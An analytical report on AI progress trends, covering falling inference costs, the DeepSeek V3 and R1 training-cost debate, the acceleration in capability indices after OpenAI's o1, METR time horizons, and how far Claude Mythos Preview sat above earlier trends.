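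Other evidence points to a fall, at least for buyers who switch to the cheapest option. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. The underlying study, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, tracks the lowest price of reaching each level of performance since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. This is close to what METR's inverse function requires. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on that study's cost frontier, so they can't contradict its estimate.

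### Do training and running improve at the same rate?

Forecasts of automated AI research depend on how quickly models become more efficient to run, because that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes half of its estimate from the 3.2-fold yearly gain for open-weight models on GPQA, shown in the table of benchmark costs. The other half comes from three studies of training: 2.7 times a year for language models, 2.5 for image recognition, and 1.1 for the part of the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that doesn't depend on scale. The pooled rate is 2.5 times a year. Karthik Tadepalli, who wrote the paper, concludes that the measurements from training models and from running them agree.

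The 1.1 figure is much lower than the other three because it excludes the transformer's growing advantage and Chinchilla scaling, while the 2.7 for language models includes both. Replacing the 1.1 with the full gain from the same study, 2.2 times a year, would bring the four figures closer together but raise the pooled rate only to 2.8.

A more serious objection is that the training figures mostly describe the decade before 2024, while the running figure describes 2024 and 2025. For recent models, the direct estimates of training efficiency have median gains of 10 and 16 times a year, and Anson Ho's overall guess is 10. A gain of about 3 times a year in running models looks slow by comparison, although the intervals overlap.

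There is also reason to expect the two rates to differ. Epoch AI's equation for language models splits the yearly gain in training into a rate a for parameters and a rate b for data. Running a model uses its parameters but not its training text, so the computation per token falls only at rate a. If parameters and data contributed equally, a tenfold yearly fall in training compute would cut the computation per token by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

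That happens to match the open-weight figure for GPQA, so a training rate of 10 and a running rate of 3 could both be right. A training rate of 2.7 would imply a running rate of only 1.6. The match is weak evidence, because the equal split is an assumption and the calculation ignores changes in answer length and the practice of training small models for longer than necessary. But it does mean that similar training and running rates are not, by themselves, evidence that either is correct.

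## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: was the training cost on trend?

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a language model called V3 and reported that training it had cost about $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. The cost of reaching a given capability already falls severalfold every year, so a low cost alone doesn't show a break in the trend, although many people took the two releases as proof that the economics of AI had suddenly changed. V3 broke the trend only if it cost less to train than we would expect from the trend for a model of its quality at the end of 2024.

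### Two releases and a fall in share prices

Specialists noticed V3's training cost immediately. *DeepSeek v3*, by the programmer Simon Willison, called it by far the most interesting detail of the release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had needed 11 times as many hours of chip time, and Willison concluded that a frontier-class model, at least by 2024 standards, could now be trained for less than $6 million.

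The wider public took notice only after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The following Monday, 27 January, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by 17%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* cites Forbes for the claim that no company had ever lost so much value in a day. Greg McKenna (2025) reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* that the losses had spread to other chip companies and to power companies. Shares in Constellation Energy, which had risen sharply the year before as a bet on AI, fell by 20%.

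McKenna's story for Fortune also said that DeepSeek's new model had cost under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 reportedly cost, and that it matched or beat o1 on several benchmarks. But the $6 million was the cost of V3, and the model that matched o1 was R1, whose additional training cost DeepSeek had not yet published. The V3 figure had already been public for a month by the day of the fall.

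### Where the $5.6 million comes from

DeepSeek measured the training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. Its chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. As Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* relates, each trillion tokens of pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours, and V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

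14.8 × 180,000 = 2.664 million GPU-hours

Later stages of training brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The figure is an estimate of what it would have cost to rent the 2,048 chips used to train V3. DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster, so it never paid this amount.

Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had hidden the true number of hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* finds this implausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do that in the reported time, the chips had to run at only about 23% of their maximum speed, so the hours look high for a model of this kind. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, also found the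 reported hours sufficient, using a somewhat higher count of operations per token. The 2025 paper *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* uses general scaling formulas to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported, and concludes that V3 did not depart from earlier scaling laws.

The $5.6 million leaves out research, experiments, failed runs, staff and the purchase of the chips. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, shows how routine work adds to the total. In one stage of post-training, its developers tested four learning rates in parallel, each for 36 hours on 256 chips, then spent about 12 more hours on evaluation and related work. Another stage took several days instead of 18 hours because the cluster was unstable. The report gives the elapsed time of each stage because a single dollar figure hides such costs.

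At the other extreme, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with a further $944 million to operate them. Some reports presented this as the real cost of the model. But those servers also supported research, other models and the company's customers, so their cost isn't comparable with the $5.6 million for one model's training run. The popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions made the same mistake, because it compared DeepSeek's cost for one training run with American companies' much broader spending.

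DeepSeek published R1's cost in September 2025, with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in Nature. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. Of those hours, 101,000 went into R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples. Creating training examples took 5,000 hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000. Epoch AI had earlier guessed about $1 million. Its largest uncertainty was the number of answers the model generated at each step.

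The new number also caused confusion. The CTV News headline *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* leaves out V3, the base model R1 was built on. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for V3. Training V3 and R1 cost $5.87 million in total, excluding DeepSeek's trial runs on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

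### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from a mixture-of-experts design. Most of V3's layers contain 257 small sub-networks, or experts. Every token passes through one shared expert and eight of the other 256, which a routing mechanism picks. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. A conventional model of the same total size would need 18 times as many operations per token, but it would probably also be more capable, so the efficiency gain is much smaller than 18-fold.

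This design is hard to run efficiently because the experts sit on different chips, and each token's data must travel between them. Epoch AI calculated that sending the data to the experts once for every layer and token could take 11 days on the slower of the cluster's two networks, and training needs several such transfers. Without measures to reduce this delay, the transfers alone could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek had the chips calculate while data was in transit and sent tokens to experts on nearby chips, where the connections were faster.

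The second method, compressed attention, mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier text to avoid recomputing them, and in long conversations these take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's method stores them in compressed form and expands them when needed, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic. DeepSeek's tests on its previous model suggested that compression also gave better quality than other ways of saving memory. If so, it reduced training compute too, because a smaller training run could reach the same quality.

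DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in low precision, using 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The chips can perform roughly twice as many of these operations per second, though the rounding errors are larger. Low precision therefore makes training faster and cheaper without reducing the number of operations (FLOP).

Nearly all of V3's 11-fold saving in chip time over Llama 3.1 405B came from needing fewer operations. Meta's run took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million GPU-hours, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip. The figure for V3's pretraining is almost exactly the same. The speed gained from low precision seems to have roughly offset the slowdown from running so many experts on chips with slow connections.

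### Amodei's test

Days after the fall in Nvidia's shares, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that V3's cost was about what the existing trend predicted. He accepted DeepSeek's figure, though he noted that outsiders could verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens. His test multiplies two factors:

expected saving = r^t × w

Here r is the factor by which the cost of a fixed capability falls each year, t is the age gap between the models in years, and w is an allowance for V3's lower quality. Amodei guessed that r was about 4. He treated the comparable American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, as about a year older, so t is about 1. He also judged that V3 was weaker by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, so an American developer could have reached V3's level with half the money, which makes w about 2. The expected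 saving is 4 × 2, so a model 8 times cheaper than its American counterparts would have been on trend.

The actual saving depends on what those counterparts cost. Amodei disclosed only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost between 3.6 and 9 times as much as V3. He concluded that DeepSeek was at best on trend and probably fell short of it.

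A full year overstates the age gap, however. He says Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, while DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. He therefore describes V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. That gap lowers the expected saving from a factor of 8 to a factor of 4.5 to 6.3. This is near the middle of the 3.6 to 9 range, so his figures support "about on trend" better than "probably not even that".

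### Other rates and an independent comparison

The result also depends on the yearly rate, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table shows how many times cheaper V3 should have been under three rates and three sets of assumptions.

| Yearly fall in cost | One-year gap, V3 weaker by a factor of 2 | Gap of 7–10 months, V3 weaker by a factor of 2 | Gap of 7–10 months, V3 equally good |
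|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6× | 3.8–5.0× | 1.9–2.5× |
| 4× | 8× | 4.5–6.3× | 2.2–3.2× |
| 10× | 20× | 7.7–13.6× | 3.8–6.8× |

The last column matters because V3 wasn't clearly weaker than both American models. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on most benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (59.1% to 49.9%) and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems (42.0% to 38.8%). GPT-4o did better on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat V3 on both GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified but did much worse in competition mathematics. An allowance of 2 is therefore reasonable when comparing V3 with Sonnet, but hard to justify when comparing it with GPT-4o.

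Comparing training compute avoids relying on a competitor's private accounts. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25, or 11 to 12 times V3's compute. If the actual saving was a factor of 11, then with Amodei's one-year gap and allowance for a factor of 2, V3 was about three months ahead of a trend of 4 times a year, between six and seven months ahead of a trend of 3 times, and about three months behind a trend of 10 times.

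The slowest of these rates may be the fairest for comparing FLOP. Amodei's factor of 4 a year seems to include savings from cheaper and better-used hardware. If hardware prices fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3.

The compute estimates for the American models are rough. Neither company published the figures, so Epoch AI inferred them from benchmark scores, using other models whose compute it knew. This method is nearly circular. If Anthropic trained its models unusually efficiently, Sonnet's high scores would make its compute look larger than it was, and DeepSeek's saving would look larger too. In a check on DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the true 1.0 × 10^24. Its average error was a factor of 2.2. An error of that size in Sonnet's figure would put the actual saving between about 5 and 24 times, a range that includes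 the on-trend values of 6, 8 and 20.

The compute of Llama 3.1 405B is much better known, because Meta published the model's size and the amount of training text. It also used nearly 12 times as much compute as V3. Meta released it five months before V3, and V3 scored higher, so the comparison needs no adjustment for V3 being a weaker model. If the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 4 each year, V3 should have needed 1.8 times less than Llama. The actual gap of nearly 12 times puts V3 about 16 months ahead of the trend.

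Llama is a poor baseline, and most of that large 16-month jump probably reflects Meta's inefficiency. Llama used all of its parameters for every token, and Meta's models lacked several of the methods that made V3 efficient. Epoch AI notes that the smaller Llama 3 70B also performed clearly worse than V3, despite using about twice the training compute. Catch-up lines that start from Grok 3 have the same problem. Taken together, the comparisons suggest that V3 was somewhere between on trend and about half a year ahead, but they are too uncertain to narrow that range.

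### Reasons to doubt the verdict

Amodei had an interest in the outcome. He leads a company that competes with DeepSeek, and his essay argues for stricter American controls on chip exports to China. A Chinese company that could match American models at a small fraction of the normal cost would weaken the argument that such controls preserve an American lead. He also gave no exact cost for Sonnet and none for GPT-4o, so readers couldn't check the most important number in his comparison.

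Another weakness is that he chose all the inputs after seeing V3's cost. A 2020 paper from his team estimated algorithmic progress at 1.68 times a year. With that rate, a one-year gap and the allowance of 2, the expected saving would be only 3.4 times. But he had good reasons to think progress had sped up and to add the effect of hardware, and later measurements mostly support a rate of 4 times a year or more.

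The test covers only V3, so it doesn't address a different objection based on R1. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched its successor about four months later. Amodei considered R1 much less interesting than V3 as engineering. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains, and that several companies with a good base model could therefore produce a reasoning model cheaply. He expected this period to end quickly as spending grew. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 fits his explanation well.

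The idea behind R1 was less clearly routine. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Amodei had deliberately played down R1-Zero. The team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. In September 2025 Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. R1 may therefore have mattered more for showing other researchers a working method than for its cost. OpenAI may already have known the method but had not published it.

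### Cheap, capable or ahead

In the debate of January 2025, people treated three claims as one: that DeepSeek's models were cheap to train, that they were as good as any others, and that China had taken the lead.

V3's final training run took roughly a tenth of the compute used to train comparable American models, if the estimates for those models are about right. R1's low price to customers is much weaker evidence of efficiency. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, but Epoch AI attributes most of that 27-fold difference to OpenAI's high profit margin and DeepSeek's very low one.

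Cheap training was bad news for Nvidia's investors only if it led companies to buy fewer chips. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price baffling. In his view, companies respond to each gain in efficiency by spending as much or more to train better models, because those models are worth so much.

Whether the models were at the frontier depends on what they are compared with. o1 beats R1 on six of the 11 measures for which DeepSeek's paper gives both scores, though two of the six come from the same programming contest. R1 did slightly better in mathematics (79.8% to 79.2% on the 2024 AIME competition), while o1 answered many more obscure factual questions correctly (47.0% to 30.1% on SimpleQA). Companies tend to choose benchmarks on which their own models do well, so o1 was probably somewhat better overall. V3 was close to the best models that had no reasoning training, but behind Claude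 3.5 Sonnet on practical coding.

Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. Amodei cited a report that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many. He found it significant that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost, which had never happened before.

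He predicted that American companies would soon reach similar costs through their own progress. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives training figures for one such case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from August 2025. Training it took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. That is less than V3's $5.6 million, though gpt-oss-120b may have learned from larger OpenAI models.

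## OpenAI's o1 and the faster trend since 2024

OpenAI first released o1, the model that R1 roughly matched, on 12 September 2024 in two early versions, o1-preview and o1-mini. They scored well above earlier models, and the top score then rose about twice as fast as before. The jump was visible within days, but confirming the faster trend took more than a year of further releases, and analysts still disagree about when it began.

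### What reasoning training does

To make a reasoning model, a developer takes an ordinary language model such as GPT-4o, trains it on examples of step-by-step reasoning and then applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, mostly ones with checkable answers, and the training makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. As it reasons, the trained model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

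Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates that this training initially added less than 20% to the compute used for the underlying model. On some tests it made a large difference. In Codeforces programming contests, o1-preview ranked at the 62nd percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o at the 11th, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*. Converting that gain into months of progress requires knowing how fast Codeforces results were already rising. The ECI has a longer record than Codeforces for this kind of comparison.

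### Sizing the jump

The best ECI score before o1 was 130.0, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024. In Epoch AI's table, o1-mini scored 136.6 only 84 days later, slightly more than o1-preview's 135.8. The gain was 6.64 points. At the earlier pace of about 6 points a year, that is

6.64 / 6 = 1.11 years, or 13.3 months.

o1-mini arrived after 2.8 months, about ten and a half months early. The table repeats this calculation for both ends of the score's 90% interval.

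| Score used for o1-mini | Gain in points | Months needed at 6 points a year | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133.0 (lower end) | 2.97 | 5.9 | 3 |
| 136.6 (central) | 6.64 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
| 138.0 (upper end) | 8.02 | 16.0 | 13 |

The pace of 6 points a year is less certain than it appears in the table. Epoch AI fitted it to non-reasoning models up to GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, so nobody could have used it in September 2024. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose only 3.8 points in 15 months, or 3 points a year. At that pace, o1-mini was two years early. A separate Epoch AI analysis that starts in December 2021 gives an earlier pace of 8.3 points a year, which would make o1-mini about seven months early.

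A prediction interval gives a more cautious result. Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning was at 132.6 in mid-September 2024, with a 90% interval from about 127 to 138. o1-mini's score was high but inside that range. The full version of o1, released on 17 December, scored 142.7, when the top of the range was 139, so by this test the break became clear only in December.

### A lead that kept growing

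Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models without reasoning. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other was at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. The reasoning line then rises by 14 points a year.

Models' lead over the old trend line kept growing after o1, whereas a one-time jump would have left it at about nine months. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was nearly two years ahead of the line, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was about three years ahead. These leads are rough estimates because the old line is an extrapolation after February 2025. Developers had moved their best work to reasoning models by then, and non-reasoning models might have improved faster with the same attention.

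### Why the break has two dates

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It uses the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, and fits two straight lines that have to meet:

score = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − T)

Here t is the date and T is the breakpoint. The last term is zero until T, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. For any given T, an ordinary regression finds the other three numbers. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of T and kept the one with the smallest total squared error. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an increase that Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

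A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI also compared the two using standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both measures. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line scored better 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the measure. The date of the bend is much less certain than the acceleration, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

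The April date is partly a result of requiring the two lines to meet. Because the formula has no sudden step, it fits a jump in September followed by a steeper slope in much the same way as a bend in the spring. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the other line in February 2024, about seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model.

Progress may also have sped up that spring, without any reasoning models. The record rose 3.5 points in the 112 days from Claude 3 Opus at the end of February to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, or about 11 points a year. But this may be noise, since the uncertainty intervals on those early scores are several points wide.

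Both dates were chosen partly in hindsight. The April date came from a kind of search that often found a nonexistent acceleration in Ho and colleagues' simulations. The September date has an independent justification, because a new kind of model came out that month. But an analyst looking back at 2024 for a turning point could also have made a case for May, when GPT-4o came out.

A better test is how well each curve predicts models it wasn't fitted to. In April 2026 Epoch AI ran this test with eight curves on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the next six months of results, then added another model and repeated. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves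 also predicted well, so the evidence that progress sped up is considerably stronger than the evidence that the trend broke on any particular date.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows a model five attempts at each machine-learning problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. Still, the three measures that did speed up are mostly about mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that people design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore both show faster progress from 2024 because of a shared flaw in measurement, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than agreement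 between unrelated tests.

### METR's time horizon and its three doubling times

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide enough range, from single steps of a few seconds to research problems on which experts spend eight hours. It then fits an S-shaped curve like the ECI's to each model's successes and failures:

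chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log m)))

where m is the human working time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the chance of success is 50%. A straight line through the logarithms of the record-setting horizons gives the trend, which METR states as a doubling time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and gives doubling times for three starting dates.

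| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17× |

Each row on the new tasks fairly describes the same chart, but the rates lead to very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Extending its result to the end of 2026 gives about 22 hours at the slowest rate, 45 hours at the middle one and 124 hours at the fastest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster describes choosing between these rates and settling on 24 hours, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

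A later starting date may give a faster rate because progress sped up. Epoch AI looked for a breakpoint in METR's series and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. But with fewer models in the fit, one or two of them can also change the rate more easily. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and METR gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

The choice of tasks matters about as much. On the new tasks, the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The doubling time calculated from those two models alone fell from 159 days to 109, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so give a slightly different trend.

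In March 2026 METR also corrected a modelling error, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals about a month of progress at the fastest of the three rates, so the correction affects the level of the horizons more than their trend. According to Globaia, the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days in April, almost the same as in January.

The larger problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the task set nearly saturated. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, and the best models reached that limit in the spring of 2026. The time horizon is therefore good evidence of an acceleration in 2024 and 2025, but it can't show whether the acceleration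 continued.

### A tenfold gain from reasoning

Ho and Berg also estimated the compute-efficiency gain from reasoning models, much as Ho did for gpt-oss-20b. They estimated that OpenAI's older recipe would have needed about 9 times the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely base model, to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, most estimates of the gain were between 1 and 100 times, centered around 10.

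At Epoch AI's estimated rate of 2.7 times a year for language models up to 2023, a tenfold gain would have taken about 28 months. Ho and Berg think reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. But that comparison depends on scale. If the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues is right, the transformer gave large training runs far more than a tenfold gain.

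Training accounts for only part of the gain. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning, and Ho and Berg assume that it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, training and longer answers each contributed roughly a factor of 3. Extended reasoning made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text, so users paid for much of the gain from longer answers. The estimate would change with a different limit on answer length.

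Reasoning raised scores by more than 5 percentage points on most of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked, but didn't raise them at all on about a tenth. It did little for creative writing or for guessing where a photograph was taken. The tenfold figure comes from mathematics and science questions, so it probably overstates the gain for work in general.

### Whether the faster slope lasted

Others besides Amodei expected the easy gains from reasoning training to end soon. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argued in 2025 that developers could keep increasing the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every few months for perhaps a year, until it used about as much as the largest training runs. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a similar slowdown that year or the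 next.

Growth in the ECI record has not slowed so far. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. No model released in the next two months beat Fable 5, but GPT-6 Astra's score in September put the record back on the trend line. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives a rate of 14 points a year. Either developers found other sources of progress as reasoning training matured, or the limit was further away than expected.

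The newest record may be the start of a faster trend. Globaia gives a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicts 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. That would put Fable 5.2 about five months ahead of the trend and at the upper edge of the interval. Epoch AI has probably refitted the index since it drew that line, so the score is a reason to watch the next releases but does not yet count as a second break.

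Anthropic's internal data also suggests that progress has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks examining the data, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The rate went from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

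Some of that acceleration comes from Anthropic catching up. In late September 2025, its best model on Epoch AI's table was about 3 points behind GPT-5. By June 2026, Anthropic held the record, having gained 15.6 points while the record rose by 12.5. When METR added other companies' models to the calculation, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR notes that 1.4 could be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

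Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks the internal models rule out that explanation, but outsiders can't check them, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most useful. The baseline is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

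## Claude Mythos Preview: how far above the trend was it?

The step up in Claude's scores came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only selected partners got access, through Project Glasswing, and they used the model to secure their own code. Most people who argued about Mythos Preview therefore had to rely on a limited set of published scores. Their estimates of its lead over the trend range from nothing to ten months.

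### Five months ahead of earlier Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's capabilities and risks, introduced a private version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method to fit the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, but with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and tests link the internal results to the public ones, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable.

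Nine days later, Anthropic's system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave the size of the lead. A straight line through the eight record-setting Claude models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it:

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or 5.1 months.

The true figure could be quite different, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview's score precisely. Anthropic later reported a 95% interval of about ±4 points for the model's successor, Mythos 5. An interval that wide would put Mythos Preview between 1.6 and 8.6 months ahead of the trend, even if the trend line were exactly right.

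The lead also depends on the date it is measured from. It is 6.5 months if measured from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version, and 3 months if measured from June, when Anthropic released the successor and most customers first got a comparable model.

### One jump, several slope ratios

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of research progress into one, so the company also needed to know whether its progress had accelerated. Its test fits one line up to a breakpoint and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The test includes only Claude models that set a new high. Anthropic put the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes used to calculate the lowest and highest ratios.

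| Breakpoint | Months until Mythos Preview | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 3.8 months |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 6.6 months |

The ratio changes so much because the same lead is spread over different lengths of time. Suppose a model is L months ahead of the old trend and arrives w months after the breakpoint. It has made w + L months of normal progress in w months, so

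slope ratio = (w + L) / w = 1 + L/w.

A model five months ahead gives a ratio of 3.5 over a two-month window, 2.1 over 4.4 months and 1.4 over a year. The last column shows the leads found by solving for L. They agree with each other and with the 5.1 months much better than the ratios do, so the lead is the more useful number. Some ratios are above Anthropic's twofold threshold and some are below it, but the policy counts only acceleration that comes from AI.

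The higher ratio depends on two models released 61 days apart. AI Impacts waits for a third point before it accepts a new trend, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue. On Anthropic's chart, the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview looks like only about 8 points, which would make the ratio about 3. The old slope is also uncertain, since the estimate fell from about 15.5 points a year in the Mythos report to 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 report nine days later.

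### One or two months ahead of the industry

The comparisons so far include only Claude models. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from about four weeks after the announcement, instead estimates the model's score on the public ECI. It applies Epoch AI's published code to the benchmarks that appear in both the index and Anthropic's report. The resulting score of 160.4 is about one month ahead of the trend for all developers, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding several tests that Epoch AI leaves out raises the score to 161.5 and the lead to two months.

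Later data support this estimate. Epoch AI's trend line, extended back from mid-November 2026 at 14 points a year, was at about 159.5 on the day of the announcement. A score of 160.4 was therefore less than one month ahead of the trend, and a score of 161.5 was less than two months ahead.

The writer Ramez Naam made a similar conversion. He concluded that Mythos Preview had broken the trend for Claude but not for the industry, because earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's best and the new one moved narrowly ahead. His calculation is doubtful, because he had Claude do the conversion and at least one older score on his chart doesn't match the public figure. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, also questioned whether the comparison meant anything. But *How good is Mythos?* reached much the same conclusion from the benchmark scores, so Naam was probably right.

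Mowshowitz accepts the comparison but thinks the Claude-only line is the right one. He argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Claude models have weaknesses specific to them that lower their ECI scores, and that Mythos Preview presumably shares these. If it no longer trails despite them, people should expect more of future Claude models. This is a good reason to call the model a break from Anthropic's trend, but it doesn't show that the field sped up, because a company can catch up without moving the frontier any faster.

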